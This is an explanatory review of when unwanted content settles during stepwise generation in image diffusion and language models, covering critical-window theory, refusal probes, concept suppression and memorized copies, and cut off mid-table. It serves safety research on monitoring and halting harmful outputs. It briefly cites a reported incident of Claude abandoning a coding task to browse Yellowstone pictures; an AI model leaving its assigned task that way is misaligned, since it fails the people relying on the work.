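# When unwanted content is settled during step-by-step generation in image and language models

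## How stepwise generation works and what it means for content to be settled

Image generators and language models build their output in many small steps. A diffusion model, the kind of system behind most image generators, starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. A language model usually writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. An operator can therefore inspect an unfinished output or change how the rest is generated. Researchers have tried to prevent unwanted results, such as a forbidden image, a near-copy of a training picture or a harmful answer, by changing the first steps, and also by monitoring the generation and stopping it later. Which approach works better depends on when the unwanted result becomes unavoidable, and papers use "decided", "locked" and "committed" for different conditions.

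### From noise to picture

Most diffusion models for images do not work on pixels directly. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, its latent, and can turn a latent back into a picture. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, set out the mechanics for this common design. Training mixes the latent of a real picture with random noise:

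noisy latent = √a × clean latent + √(1 − a) × noise

When a is close to 0, the mixture is almost pure noise, and when a is 1, it is the clean latent. During training, the network receives the mixture and the picture's caption and learns to predict the noise in the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise. In each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and the sampler (the procedure that applies the predictions) uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. Papers often number these steps downwards, from the noisiest to zero, but step numbers here count up from the start of generation.

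Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the finished latent at any step:

estimate = (noisy latent − √(1 − a) × predicted noise) / √a

The sampler mixes this estimate with the predicted noise again, at a lower noise level, and repeats the process. The estimate shows roughly where the generation is heading long before it ends. Early estimates tend to be vague because the prediction that minimises the average error is the mean of all the clean latents that fit the noisy one, and at high noise many fit.

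The text prompt enters the network as an extra input at every step. On its own it often has too weak an effect, so most systems add classifier-free guidance, here simply "guidance". Training omits the caption at random, which teaches one network to predict the noise both with and without a prompt. At each step the sampler then combines the two predictions:

guided noise = g × (prediction with the prompt) + (1 − g) × (prediction without it)

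With g at 7.5, a common setting, this comes to 7.5 times the first prediction minus 6.5 times the second, which exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. Kim and colleagues show that the guided latent becomes the input to both predictions at the next step, so even the prediction made without the prompt is partly shaped by it. Deleting a bad prompt halfway through therefore does not undo its earlier influence.

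### Writing in order, and out of order

Language models usually generate text by autoregressive decoding, which Aboulalaâ (2026) describes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens, and computes a score for each token from the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Ordinary decoding never revises a token after appending it.

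In a chat model without a chain of thought (reasoning text that comes before the answer), the reply starts with the first generated token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that any choice between refusing and complying therefore happens at the boundary between prompt and reply. A reasoning model generates its chain of thought first, also token by token, so a refusal can form before the reasoning, at some sentence within it, or only at the transition to the final reply.

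Masked diffusion language models don't have to write text in reading order. They start from a row of blanks. At each denoising step, the network predicts every blank at once, and the program keeps the most confident predictions and blanks out the rest again (*Targeted Remasking*, 2026). A token is committed when it becomes visible for good. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tracked commitment in the model LLaDA-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with 512 positions and 512 steps. The final answer, though printed at the end, was committed 22.9% of the way through the steps, while the median token of the reasoning above it was committed at 50.1%. In 73.9% of responses, the answer was committed before that median token. The order of the finished text is therefore not a reliable guide to what was settled first. The order of commitment depends on the model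 as well as the method. On the same problems, Dream-7B, which its developers adapted from an autoregressive model, usually committed its answer after the reasoning.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, use an experiment that applies to all these systems. They cut off the end of a finished story about a cat and have the model write a new ending, or they add noise to a picture of a cat and have the model denoise it. If nearly every new version still has a cat, what remained after the cut or the noise was enough to settle that feature, but if dogs begin to appear, it wasn't. They use it to study critical windows, short stretches of generation in which one feature becomes settled.

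### Readable, settled, irreversible

An outcome is readable at a step if someone can predict it from the partial output or the model's internal state. It is settled if ordinary continuations from that step nearly always reach it. It is irreversible if an intervention of a stated strength no longer changes it.

A probe can predict an outcome before it is settled. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, on the hidden state (the vector of numbers the model computes) at the first token of the reasoning. Across four models, the probe predicted whether the reply would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC shows that the probe ranks prompts well, but not that each prompt has only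 one possible ending. The probe can correctly rank a prompt with a 70% chance of refusal above one with a 20% chance, even though either could still end in refusal or compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five replies from each chain. In all four of their models, two of which Ri and colleagues also tested, some prompts led to refusal with one chain of thought and compliance with another, while the replies to those prompts hardly varied once the chain was fixed.

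Failure to detect an outcome during generation is also weak evidence that it is still open, because detection depends heavily on where one looks. *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) compares two image models by applying a classifier to their first-step estimates, which are computed from pure noise. The classifier found the right class in 99.8% of samples from a model that works on the features of an image-recognition network, but in only 0.1%, close to chance, from a model that works on pixels. Such models receive the class as an input, so the right class was already very likely even when the classifier could not detect it in the blurred pixels.

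Content can also be settled without being irreversible, as copied training pictures show. For some captions, a model produces a near-identical copy of the training picture whatever noise it starts from, so the copy counts as settled before the first denoising step. Yet Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, could steer generations away from copies by changing the latent's course during denoising, in both small and large text-to-image models.

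Results for forbidden subjects are similar. Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 30 steps on prompts that other researchers had designed to produce nudity. Without any defence, 69.76% of the prompts did so, which means nudity was likely before step 1. Suppressing the concept only in steps 5 to 10 lowered the rate to 57.64%, and suppressing it only in steps 10 to 20 lowered it to 63.18%. Nudity could therefore still be prevented in some images a third of the way through. But the drop from the later suppression is under seven percentage points, and we can't tell from the figures whether nudity was already settled in the remaining images or the suppression was too weak to prevent it.

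Because of that ambiguity, irreversibility needs to be defined relative to disturbances of a stated size. Jaziri and colleagues do this for copied pictures, using a fixed deterministic sampler with a fixed schedule of steps and allowing a disturbance of length at most δ to the latent at each remaining step. A latent is in the memorization basin if every permitted sequence of disturbances still ends in a copy. A generation in the basin therefore cannot leave it later through permitted disturbances, because a later escape would also have counted as an escape from the earlier point. If δ is zero, every latent on its way to a copy is in the basin, including the starting noise, so calling it irreversible adds no information. If δ is unlimited, the basin is empty, because one large change at the last step can turn any picture into another. Real claims fall between these extremes and are hard to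 establish, because a full test would have to try every permitted disturbance, while an experiment shows only that the ones tried failed to prevent a copy.

The same caution applies to text. Committing a token seems to be the clearest case of a point of no return, but only with the ordinary decoder. *CoDR* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for committed tokens for which the model's confidence has fallen, blanks them out and fills them in again. None of these definitions covers halting a generation. An operator can discard an image even after its content has become irreversible, provided nobody has received it yet. If text streams to the user as the model produces it, the operator may be able to withhold only the rest of the reply.

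### A worked example

Let q be the share of continuations from a given partial output that are unsafe. Suppose a researcher stops a reasoning model at four points in one chain of thought, generates many continuations from each point, and gets the following results (the figures are invented).

| Share of the reasoning written | q | 4q(1 − q) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | open |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.84 | open, leaning unsafe |
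| 50% | 0.95 | 0.19 | settled |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.00 | settled |

The third column is the measure that Ri and colleagues use, 4q(1 − q). This is the variance of a single yes-or-no result, multiplied by 4 so that a fair coin gives 1. They call an outcome locked when q is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, and by that rule this one settles halfway through the reasoning. The measure hardly changes between the first two rows, although the unsafe share rises by 20 points, because variance changes little when q is near 0.5. It also doesn't show which outcome is more likely, since q = 0.05 and q = 0.95 both give 0.19.

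Small samples make outcomes look more settled than they are. With eight continuations per point, as in one of Ri and colleagues' experiments, the estimated variance for a fair coin averages 0.875 instead of 1. In the second row, where q is 0.70, all eight continuations will be unsafe about 6% of the time, and the outcome will look completely settled when it is not. Averages can also mislead by hiding differences that would matter a good deal to a defender. A mean variance of 0.2 could describe a hundred partial outputs that are all nearly settled, or eighty that are fully settled and twenty that are coin tosses.

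Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, prove that in masked diffusion language models under ordinary sampling, the average of q over all possible next steps equals its current value. The argument also applies to any sampler whose next step depends only on the current partial output, including a model that writes token by token. Changing this average requires changing the sampling itself. Half of the generations that start at 0.50 will end safely, but someone who examines only the bad ones will see q rise, as it does in the table, and may wrongly infer that sampling tends towards harm. Even at 0.95, one run in twenty ends safely without intervention.

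For the same reason, q means little unless we specify how the generation continues. Zhou and colleagues compute it twice from the same partial output, once with guidance on for the remaining steps and once with it off, and treat the difference as the remaining benefit of guidance. They measured compliance with writing constraints, not harm. Among prompts that needed guidance for only part of the run, guidance could usually be turned off early, while many tokens were still blank. An outcome can therefore be settled before most of the text that expresses it has been generated.

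Rerunning a deterministic program doesn't show when its answer became fixed. If the program always picks the most probable token, restarting it from any point on its own path reproduces the same ending. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* by computing, at each point, the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Many image samplers are deterministic too, so the prompt and the starting noise already determine the picture. Adding fresh noise, as in the cat experiment, makes it meaningful to ask when the content was settled, but the answer then depends on how much noise the experimenter adds.

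Papers use different thresholds. Zhang and colleagues require a confidence of about 0.88 in the eventual answer and no later change in the preferred answer before the answer becomes visible. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports, among other measures, the point after which the probability of the eventual action stays above 0.8. All these rules would pick the third row of the table, but only because its checkpoints are so far apart. With more closely spaced checkpoints, the looser rules could pick an earlier point in the same generation.

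### Comparing steps, and comparing harms

A step number alone is a poor measure of how far a generation has got, because models use different numbers of steps. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) runs the image model FLUX.1-schnell with 4 steps and its relative FLUX.1-dev with as many as 28, so step 4 is the end of the first process but only a seventh of the way through the second. Fractions of the whole process are easier to compare, and Yu and Lu (2026) use them in *CAST* for three current image models. At each step they measured how well the estimate of the clean image matched the prompt. The match improved steeply and then levelled off, with the sharpest bend at 0.11 of the process in SD3.5-Large, 0.14 in Qwen-Image-2512 and 0.21 in FLUX.2-dev. In a 50-step run, these bends would fall between the sixth and eleventh steps. Yu and Lu take the bend as the moment when the layout is fixed,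 but it only shows when the layout becomes readable, because this measurement did not include continuing the generation from that point in different ways to see whether the layout could still change.

Measuring progress as a fraction of the run does not make runs of different lengths fully comparable. *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026) uses a standard measure of visual distance to compare pictures that FLUX.1-dev made from the same starting noise with different numbers of steps. The 100-step picture was 0.20 from the 50-step one. The 4-step picture was 0.62 away, farther than a picture made from different noise, at 0.58. Halfway through 4 steps and halfway through 50 may therefore be points on the way to different images. In text, the length of a chain of thought is unknown until it ends, so a researcher can place an event at 20% of the reasoning afterwards, but a live monitor cannot.

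Different kinds of unwanted content may settle at different steps. In Bandara and colleagues' 30-step runs, half of the prompt's signal had entered the image by about step 4 for content such as nudity or weapons, about step 6 for ordinary objects and about step 9 for artistic styles. A forbidden subject and an imitation of a living painter's style would therefore require action at different steps, although when a signal enters is not the same as when its effect becomes irreversible. For a copied picture, the timing depends on how closely the model has fitted one particular caption and image. Kim and colleagues show that with a close enough fit, the prediction made with the prompt can match the training picture at the first step.

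In text, harmful answers and wrong answers also need to be considered separately. Whether a reply will refuse or comply may be settled before the model writes the details that would make it dangerous, which leaves time to stop it. A wrong answer has no such visible turning point. In one of Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, the model answered about 84% of questions correctly. In eight of the wrong cases, its preference had stabilised on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before that answer appeared.

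## Theory of why features are settled in short windows

Many features settle within a small part of the sampling run, even though the sampler changes its output only a little at each step. Li and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this both in diffusion models and in models that generate text token by token. The theorem concerns ordinary continuations, so it explains when a feature becomes settled but not when it becomes irreversible.

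### Degrading a sample and regenerating it

The theorem is a precise version of the cat story experiment. It starts from a process that gradually degrades a finished output by adding noise, removing tokens from the end or, for masked diffusion, masking more and more positions. The one requirement is that each degraded version depends only on the version just before it. Generation runs this process backwards, so if t is the amount of degradation, large t corresponds to the first steps of generation and t = 0 to the finished output.

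Next, we divide the model's possible outputs into groups, such as brown cats, other cats and dogs. We take a finished sample from the brown cats, degrade it by t and regenerate it with the full model, which gets no information about the group. After slight degradation, the result is a brown cat again. After complete degradation, it is whatever the model usually produces, including dogs. In between, there may be a range of t where the result is a cat of any colour but hardly ever a dog.

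The end points of that range depend on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Li and colleagues choose a small error ε and define:

- the lower end point, as the smallest t at which degraded brown cats and degraded cats of all colours are at most ε apart;
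- the upper end point, as the largest t at which degraded cats and degraded non-cats are still at least 1 − ε² apart.

For every t between the two, the distribution of regenerated samples differs from the distribution of cats by at most

ε × (1 + max(1, W) / √2)

where W is the probability of everything that isn't a cat divided by the probability of a cat. If half of all outputs are cats, W is 1, and an ε of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.085.

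Unwanted content is often rare, which makes W large and the bound weak. If the larger group makes up 1% of outputs, W is 99, and even an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.71, which is almost useless. A bound of 0.1 would need an ε of about 0.0014, so the degraded groups could overlap by only two parts in a million. Rare content may still settle abruptly, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. This problem does not arise for a prompt that usually leads to the content, because W is then calculated from the outputs for that prompt.

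The proof has two parts. The first compares samples regenerated from brown cats with samples regenerated from cats of all colours. Above the lower end point, the degraded versions of the two groups are almost indistinguishable, and running the same program on both cannot make them easier to tell apart, so this part adds at most ε to the error. The second part compares samples regenerated from cats with the cats themselves. The program would reproduce the cats exactly if it used only the cat part of the distribution, but it uses the whole distribution, so the error is at most the probability, given by Bayes' rule, that the degraded sample came from something other than a cat. Below the upper end point, this probability is small on average because degraded cats and degraded non-cats barely overlap. The bound on this probability involves the square root of the overlap, which is why the definition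 uses ε² rather than ε.

A critical window lies between two such ranges. Regeneration returns brown cats from a point below the window and cats of any colour from a point above it. The colour settles as generation passes down through the window. The theorem describes the two sides of the window but not how the change happens inside it. Its results are averages over many samples, but they still constrain individual ones. If 99% of regenerations keep a feature on average, then at most a fifth of the partial outputs can have less than a 95% chance of keeping it.

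An earlier theorem by Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, covered only diffusion models. It required each group to consist of single-peaked clouds of a well-behaved kind, and its error bound grew with the number of dimensions. The newer proof does not require such groups, and its error bound does not grow with dimension. Li and colleagues describe it in the preprint as free of assumptions about the distribution, but in the abstract of the published version as making "very few". Any collection of outputs can be divided into groups, so the division requires no assumption. The end points are more demanding, because the theorem has content only if the lower one lies below the upper one, which is not guaranteed.

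### Two Gaussian clouds

The simplest example has two equally likely classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of unit spread, with centres at +μ and −μ. Noising for a time t shrinks the data by a factor e^(−t) and adds just enough noise to keep the spread at 1. The clouds therefore keep their size while their centres move together, until each is only

s = |μ| e^(−t)

from the midpoint. This is the remaining signal. Only the position along the line between the centres carries information about the class, so the number of dimensions drops out. At position x on that line, the log-odds in favour of the positive class are 2sx. A typical point from that class sits at x = s, which gives log-odds of 2s².

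| Remaining signal s | Log-odds at a typical point | Chance of the right class there | Average chance over all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 54% | 54% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 78% |
| 3 | 18 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

The average is lower than the typical value because noise moves some points to the wrong side. The average is also the share of regenerated samples that return to their original class.

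The signal grows tenfold between the first row and the last, which takes ln 10, or about 2.3, units of noise time regardless of the number of dimensions or the distance between the centres. Moving the centres further apart makes the change happen earlier in generation, but it takes the same amount of noise time. The signal passes 1 at t = 2.3 if |μ| is 10, and at t = 4.6 if |μ| is 100. Li and colleagues prove more conservative end points for this example, which are about 4.4 units apart when ε is 0.1, again in any dimension.

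### Masked text, refusals and slow drifts

For masked text, Li and colleagues take a model that can produce only two strings, which are equally likely and differ at D positions. The process blanks each position independently with probability t. Any one of the D differing positions identifies the string if it is visible. With probability t^D, all of them are blank and the two strings can't be told apart.

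Suppose two replies differ at 100 positions, so D is 100. During generation, the chance that at least one of those positions is visible passes 10% when 0.1% of the text is visible, and 90% when 2.3% is. In a reply of 512 positions, 2.3% is about a dozen tokens. If D is 10, the same change happens between 1% and 21% of the text. The width of the window is roughly proportional to 1/D, so two replies that differ almost everywhere should separate almost at once. However, real replies are not two fixed strings, and a refusal and a harmful answer can share many words. The example also reveals positions at random, whereas masked diffusion language models tend to commit their most confident predictions first.

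In Li and colleagues' model of refusals, which is simpler still, replies come from either a safe mode or a harmful mode. The two modes are identical up to some position and become nearly disjoint within the next k tokens, so a text from the harmful mode has a probability of at most ε of being one the safe mode could also have produced. Those k tokens are the critical window. For refusals, the window is at the start of the reply, because safe replies to harmful requests open with some form of refusal. The model also fits an incident Anthropic reported, in which Claude broke off a coding task to look at pictures of Yellowstone, though there the modes separated in the middle of the run.

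The abruptness is an assumption of the theoretical model, not a result. On this account, developers can make the first few tokens less decisive by training a language model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, because a harmful opening then no longer rules out the safe mode. Li and colleagues give this as the reason such training works.

They also tried to build a detector from the two-mode picture. Text from the harmful mode should be unusually probable under that mode compared with the language model as a whole, so they compared the probabilities given by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by a copy altered to stop refusing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this comparison caught at most 10% of cases in each of seven attack categories, while a probe on hidden states caught 66% to 100%. The altered copy is only a stand-in for a harmful mode, which may explain part of the gap,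 but the two-mode picture has not produced a useful detector.

Some features settle slowly even in the theory. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a model solves a problem in many small moves, each right with probability 0.5 + Δ in a strong mode and 0.5 − Δ in a weak one. The number of moves needed to tell the modes apart grows as 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples the width of the window. The width doesn't depend on the length of the solution, but it can be hundreds of tokens when Δ is small.

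### Several windows in one generation

One generation can pass through a series of windows. Li and Chen describe this with a tree. Its root is the whole distribution, its branches are groups such as animals and cats, and its leaves are the most specific groups. They prove, for Gaussian clouds arranged in this way, that degrading a sample more returns samples from larger groups on the path to the root. Generation follows the path in the other direction, from animal to cat to brown cat.

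For Gaussian clouds, the noise time at which two groups merge is roughly the logarithm of the distance between them, so the widest divisions settle first. Suppose the two most dissimilar kinds of cat are 10 units apart and the nearest non-cat is 100 units from any cat. Going by the leading terms alone, there is a window of ln 10, or about 2.3 units of noise time, in which the species is settled and the colour is still open. The constants in the bounds shorten this window. If some cats resemble a dog more than they resemble other cats, the guarantee fails. Li and Chen call a feature "salient" when its members are closer to each other than to everything else, and only salient features have their own window.

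Gaussian noise shrinks all distances at the same rate, which limits the number of separate levels. Cloud centres placed at random in a space of many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so the clouds separate at about the same time. Text generated in order can have as many levels as it has tokens. Li and colleagues speculate that autoregressive models may therefore be able to learn more complex hierarchies than diffusion models.

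The order in which features settle also depends on how the process degrades the output. For any chosen order of positions, Li and colleagues construct a masking process under which text settles in that order. A hierarchy therefore depends on both the data and the sampler. This fits the finding that LLaDA-8B often fixes its answer before most of the reasoning that appears above it. Two models share a hierarchy if they use the same degradation process and produce nearly the same groups in the same proportions.

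### Tests on language models

Measuring total variation distance between sets of long texts would take an enormous number of samples, so Li and colleagues first used a task with few possible outputs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed five sentences by choosing one of two words for each. They cut the reply at various points and regenerated the rest, 10,000 times in all. The chance of recovering the original choices rose in steps, one at each point where the text first revealed which word the model had picked. This agrees with the theory, but the result was almost guaranteed because a single token revealed each choice.

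The more informative tests used ordinary reasoning. Li and colleagues tested the same Llama model, along with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-7B-Instruct, on the MATH competition problems and six multiple-choice sets covering science, algebra, logic, general knowledge and common misconceptions. For 400 questions from each of the seven benchmarks, they cut the chain of thought at a series of points and generated 100 new endings from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On MATH, these jumps occurred in 42.2% of Llama's responses, 30.2% of Phi-3's and 16.6% of Qwen's. In one of Phi-3's solutions, the jump came where the model first wrote the right formula.

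Responses with a window were less accurate for every model and benchmark, by between 3 percentage points (Qwen on the algebra questions) and 73 (Llama on the easier science set). Part of this gap follows from the definition of a window, so the gap alone does not establish that mistakes happen in critical windows. A window requires the chance of the eventual answer to jump by more than 0.5, which is possible only if that chance was below 0.5 just before. Responses to questions that a model answers the same way nearly every time therefore cannot contain a window, and those are often the questions it gets right. An answer that began with a low chance is also more likely to be unusual for that model, and so more likely to be wrong. A fair comparison would match responses by how uncertain the answer was at the start.

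Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable tokens, had no consistent effect on the number or size of windows. At a temperature of zero, no windows can appear because every continuation is the same. Li and colleagues also compared resampling with early exit, which means cutting the reasoning short and having the model answer at once. For Llama, early exit recovered the final answer less often than resampling did, especially in mathematics. Ordinary continuations could already be converging on an answer that the model did not yet give when asked directly.

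### Speciation and collapse

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by treating generation like a physical system that passes through phase transitions. They assume that the network exactly reproduces the ideal prediction for its training set. In many dimensions, generation then has three regimes. In the first, the latent wanders almost at random. The second begins at the speciation time, when the latent's class, such as pandas, is settled and it starts to acquire the features of that class. The third begins at the collapse time, when it is settled which single training example the latent will end up copying.

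To locate speciation, Biroli and colleagues stop a generation partway, duplicate the latent, and let the two clones continue with independent noise. They then measure how often both clones end in the same class. With an exact sampler, this is equivalent to degrading a sample and regenerating it, because the original and the regenerated sample are two independent continuations of the same noisy latent. For two Gaussian clouds, they obtain a probability of about 0.775 at the speciation time, which is the 78% in the table above for a signal of 1.

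Their general rule requires only the covariance matrix of the data. Let Λ be the variance of the data in the direction in which they vary most, which for two distant classes is the direction from one to the other. Noising reduces this variance to Λe^(−2t), and speciation happens when it is about as large as the variance of the added noise, which is close to 1. The speciation time is therefore

t = ½ ln Λ

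At this point in generation, the denoising force goes from having a single resting point midway between the classes to having two, with a barrier between them. Similarly, a cooling magnet has to settle into one of two directions.

Biroli and colleagues tested the rule with trained networks on five image collections, each reduced to two classes. They estimated a speciation time of 0.56 for ImageNet pictures shrunk to 16 pixels across and 2.05 for the larger LSUN pictures. After they rescaled time by each collection's estimate, the clone-agreement curves for all five had similar shapes and rose at about the predicted time.

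Their runs covered 5.05 units of noise time, and the noise per step grew linearly. Under the usual schedule of this kind, the predicted speciation times fall about 67% of the way through the steps for the small ImageNet pictures and 36% for LSUN. The window is not very short on this scale. If LSUN behaved like the two Gaussian clouds, the signal would rise from 0.3 to 3 between about 20% and 57% of the steps. The transition becomes abrupt relative to the whole run only as Λ grows, and it does so slowly because the speciation time increases with the logarithm of Λ.

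Collapse depends on how densely the training examples fill the space. Noise surrounds each example with a ball of possible latents. While the balls overlap, a latent doesn't belong to any one example. As generation removes noise the balls shrink, and collapse begins when their total volume is no longer enough to cover the region that new samples should occupy. For n examples from Gaussian clouds of spread σ in d dimensions, Biroli and colleagues find a collapse time of

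t = ½ ln(1 + σ² / (n^(2/d) − 1))

When σ = 1 and d = 100, the collapse time is 0.86 for 20,000 examples and 0.71 for a million. Fifty times as much data delays collapse only slightly. If the network is perfectly fitted, preventing collapse would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

Real image generators mostly produce new pictures, which Biroli and colleagues attribute to large training sets and to networks that learn a smoother function than the ideal one. They had to train on only 200 LSUN pictures or 2,000 ImageNet pictures to observe collapse. In these experiments, the predicted collapse time agreed well with how often clones ended at the same training picture and with the last moment at which the nearest training picture changed. The class is usually settled before the copy, but this order requires the class to have many members. If a caption matches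 only one training picture, joining the class already amounts to copying that picture.

### Discrete data and paired outputs

It was unclear whether the same rules would hold for language and other symbolic data, which do not vary continuously. In *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) analyse data made of N variables that are each +1 or −1. The data have two classes, with averages of +m and −m, and noise flips each variable at random. They again find both speciation and collapse. The speciation time still grows with the logarithm of the largest variance, and collapse follows the same comparison of volumes. The number of examples needed to avoid collapse also still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and exceeds 10^14 for 100 variables with m at 0.8.

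Takahashi and colleagues trained a discrete diffusion model on black-and-white images of the handwritten digits 1 and 8. Their formula predicted speciation about 41% of the way through 500 steps, and the trajectories for the two digits separated at around that point. But the model was told which digit to generate, so the test shows when the two kinds of image begin to differ, not when an undecided generation joins one of them. They also calculated how often clones would agree, and the curves for three pairs of digits crossed at the predicted time. These curves came from the training data under ideal denoising, not from runs of the trained network. Collapse was hard to observe in the strongly correlated images, so they studied it using descriptions of films by 1,128 yes-or-no tags, again with ideal denoising.

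Although both are discrete, text generators differ from this model in three ways. Their vocabularies have many thousands of tokens instead of two values, neighbouring words depend on each other, and most masked diffusion language models blank out tokens rather than flipping them. Takahashi and colleagues list extensions to more classes, more categories and interacting variables as open problems.

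*Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and Chen, 2026) extends the theory to outputs that a system generates together, such as a video and its sound. It models them as two diffusion processes that influence each other. In this model, what the two outputs have in common settles before the differences between them, and stronger coupling between the processes widens the interval. The paper proposes this "synchronization gap" as a cause of mismatches between the two outputs. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a gap appeared once the researchers introduced coupling, which they did by correlating the noise of paired digits from one ordinary model. The result supports the mathematics, but the experiment did not test real audio and video systems.

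### Conditions that real generators break

Li and colleagues apply the theorem to whatever distribution the sampler actually produces, so the result holds even for a badly trained model, but nobody can use it to predict where a window falls from the training data alone. The physicists' formulas allow such predictions but assume an ideal network. Biroli and colleagues warn that the smoothing that keeps real models from copying their training data could also disturb the early steps and give the classes the wrong proportions.

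The theorem also requires a sampler that exactly reverses the degradation process, and a guided sampler generally does not reverse the noising process used in training. Ordinary autoregressive decoding meets this condition at any temperature above zero, because cutting off the end of a text and resampling that part from the same model is an exact reversal.

The theory also fits the concepts that matter for safety less well than it fits cats and dogs. With ε at 0.1, degraded samples with and without the feature must be so distinct that an ideal observer, shown equal numbers of each, would misjudge at most one in 200. Nudity, violence and dangerous advice have many borderline cases, on which people disagree even when they see the finished output. If the two groups overlap too much to meet that limit even before any degradation, the upper end point doesn't exist, and the content may settle over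 a long stretch or at different times in different samples.

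## When the subject, layout and style of an image are settled

The theory predicts that the broadest differences between images settle first and the finer ones later. Experiments on working image generators mostly support this, but their estimates of how early it happens vary widely. This is partly because the models and samplers differ, and partly because the tests measure different things. Some measure when a feature becomes readable, some when it is settled, and others when one particular intervention stops working.

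### Re-noising cars and portraits

Li and Chen tested their 2024 theory on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 250 pictures of cars, each in 500 denoising steps, then added enough noise to each finished picture to return it to an earlier stage and denoised it again. They used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, to label both versions by background (city, road or field), size of the car and strength of its colour. The share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25% when the restart moved from step 20 to step 10. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15% when it moved from step 30 to step 10. Agreement on colour fell less sharply, between steps 50 and 30. Background and size therefore settled before colour, and all of these changes lay within the first tenth of the run. The drop for the background spanned 2% of the run, which a 50-step sampler would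 cover in a single step.

A person's apparent gender settled later. Li and Chen repeated the test with 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, each generated in 100 steps. The apparent gender stayed the same in more than 80% of the portraits after a restart from step 20, but in only about half after a restart from step 16.

The size of these drops depends partly on how much the prompt left open. The car prompt asked for a brightly coloured car on an empty street, so two unrelated pictures would often receive the same labels. Colour also varies continuously, and Li and Chen's theory doesn't cover such features because it requires clearly separate groups. They expect an orange car to turn red or yellow after less noise than it would need to turn purple.

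*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why overall shapes appear before detail by splitting an image into frequencies. Low frequencies are the slow changes across an image that make up its overall shapes, and high frequencies are the rapid changes that make up texture and fine edges. Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while random noise is equally strong in all of them. Added noise therefore obscures the detail first and the shapes last. Generation reverses this process, so the shapes return first.

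### Where the one-step estimate levels off

The bends that Yu and Lu found between 11% and 21% of the run come from CLIP scores for the one-step estimates. To locate each bend, they fitted a smooth curve s to the average scores and looked for the point of greatest curvature:

curvature = |s″| / (1 + s′²)^(3/2)

Here s′ is the slope of the curve and s″ is the rate at which the slope changes.

The formula adds the squared slope to 1, so its result depends on the units of the score. For example, the invented curve s = 0.15 × (1 − e^(−20τ)), where τ is the fraction of the run completed, makes 86% of its rise in the first tenth of the run and has its bend at 7% of the run. If we multiply the scores by 100, as many papers do, the bend moves to 30%, although nothing about the generation has changed. Comparing models in the same units is safer, but a model can still get a later bend just because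 its scores rise further.

Even a clear plateau in CLIP similarity is weaker evidence than a causal test, in which the researcher changes something partway through generation and examines the finished picture. The similarity may stop rising because the estimated image already matches every word of the prompt, but details the prompt left open, such as which side a dog stands on, could still change. CLIP similarity may also be insensitive to the changes that remain.

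Content can also be readable in the network's internal activity before the estimate levels off. Yu and Lu generated 64 pictures with FLUX.2-dev for each of ten difficult prompts and compared this activity at steps 3, 7, 14 and 21 between pictures that got a detail right and those that got it wrong. The difference was greatest at step 3 for spatial relations, such as one object standing behind another, and clearest at step 7 for the number of objects. For attributes such as colour or material, it was widespread from step 7 onwards. In a 50-step run, this model's estimate levels off at about step 11, well after the network's activity has begun to indicate whether the objects will be arranged correctly.

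Yu and Lu used the bends to choose which steps to randomise when training models by trial and error, and the training worked. But the methods they compared it with used the same steps, so the gains do not show that these were the right steps to choose.

### Changing the prompt partway

The simplest causal test removes the prompt partway through generation and lets the network continue. Yi and colleagues did this for 30,000 prompts on three models, each with two samplers, DDIM with 50 steps and DPM-Solver with 25. They compared each result with the image produced when the prompt is kept throughout. A similarity of 1 means that CLIP detects no difference between the two images.

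| Model and sampler | Prompt for first 60% | First 40% | First 20% | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DDIM | 0.996 | 0.971 | 0.838 | 0.539 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DPM-Solver | 0.994 | 0.956 | 0.798 | 0.533 |
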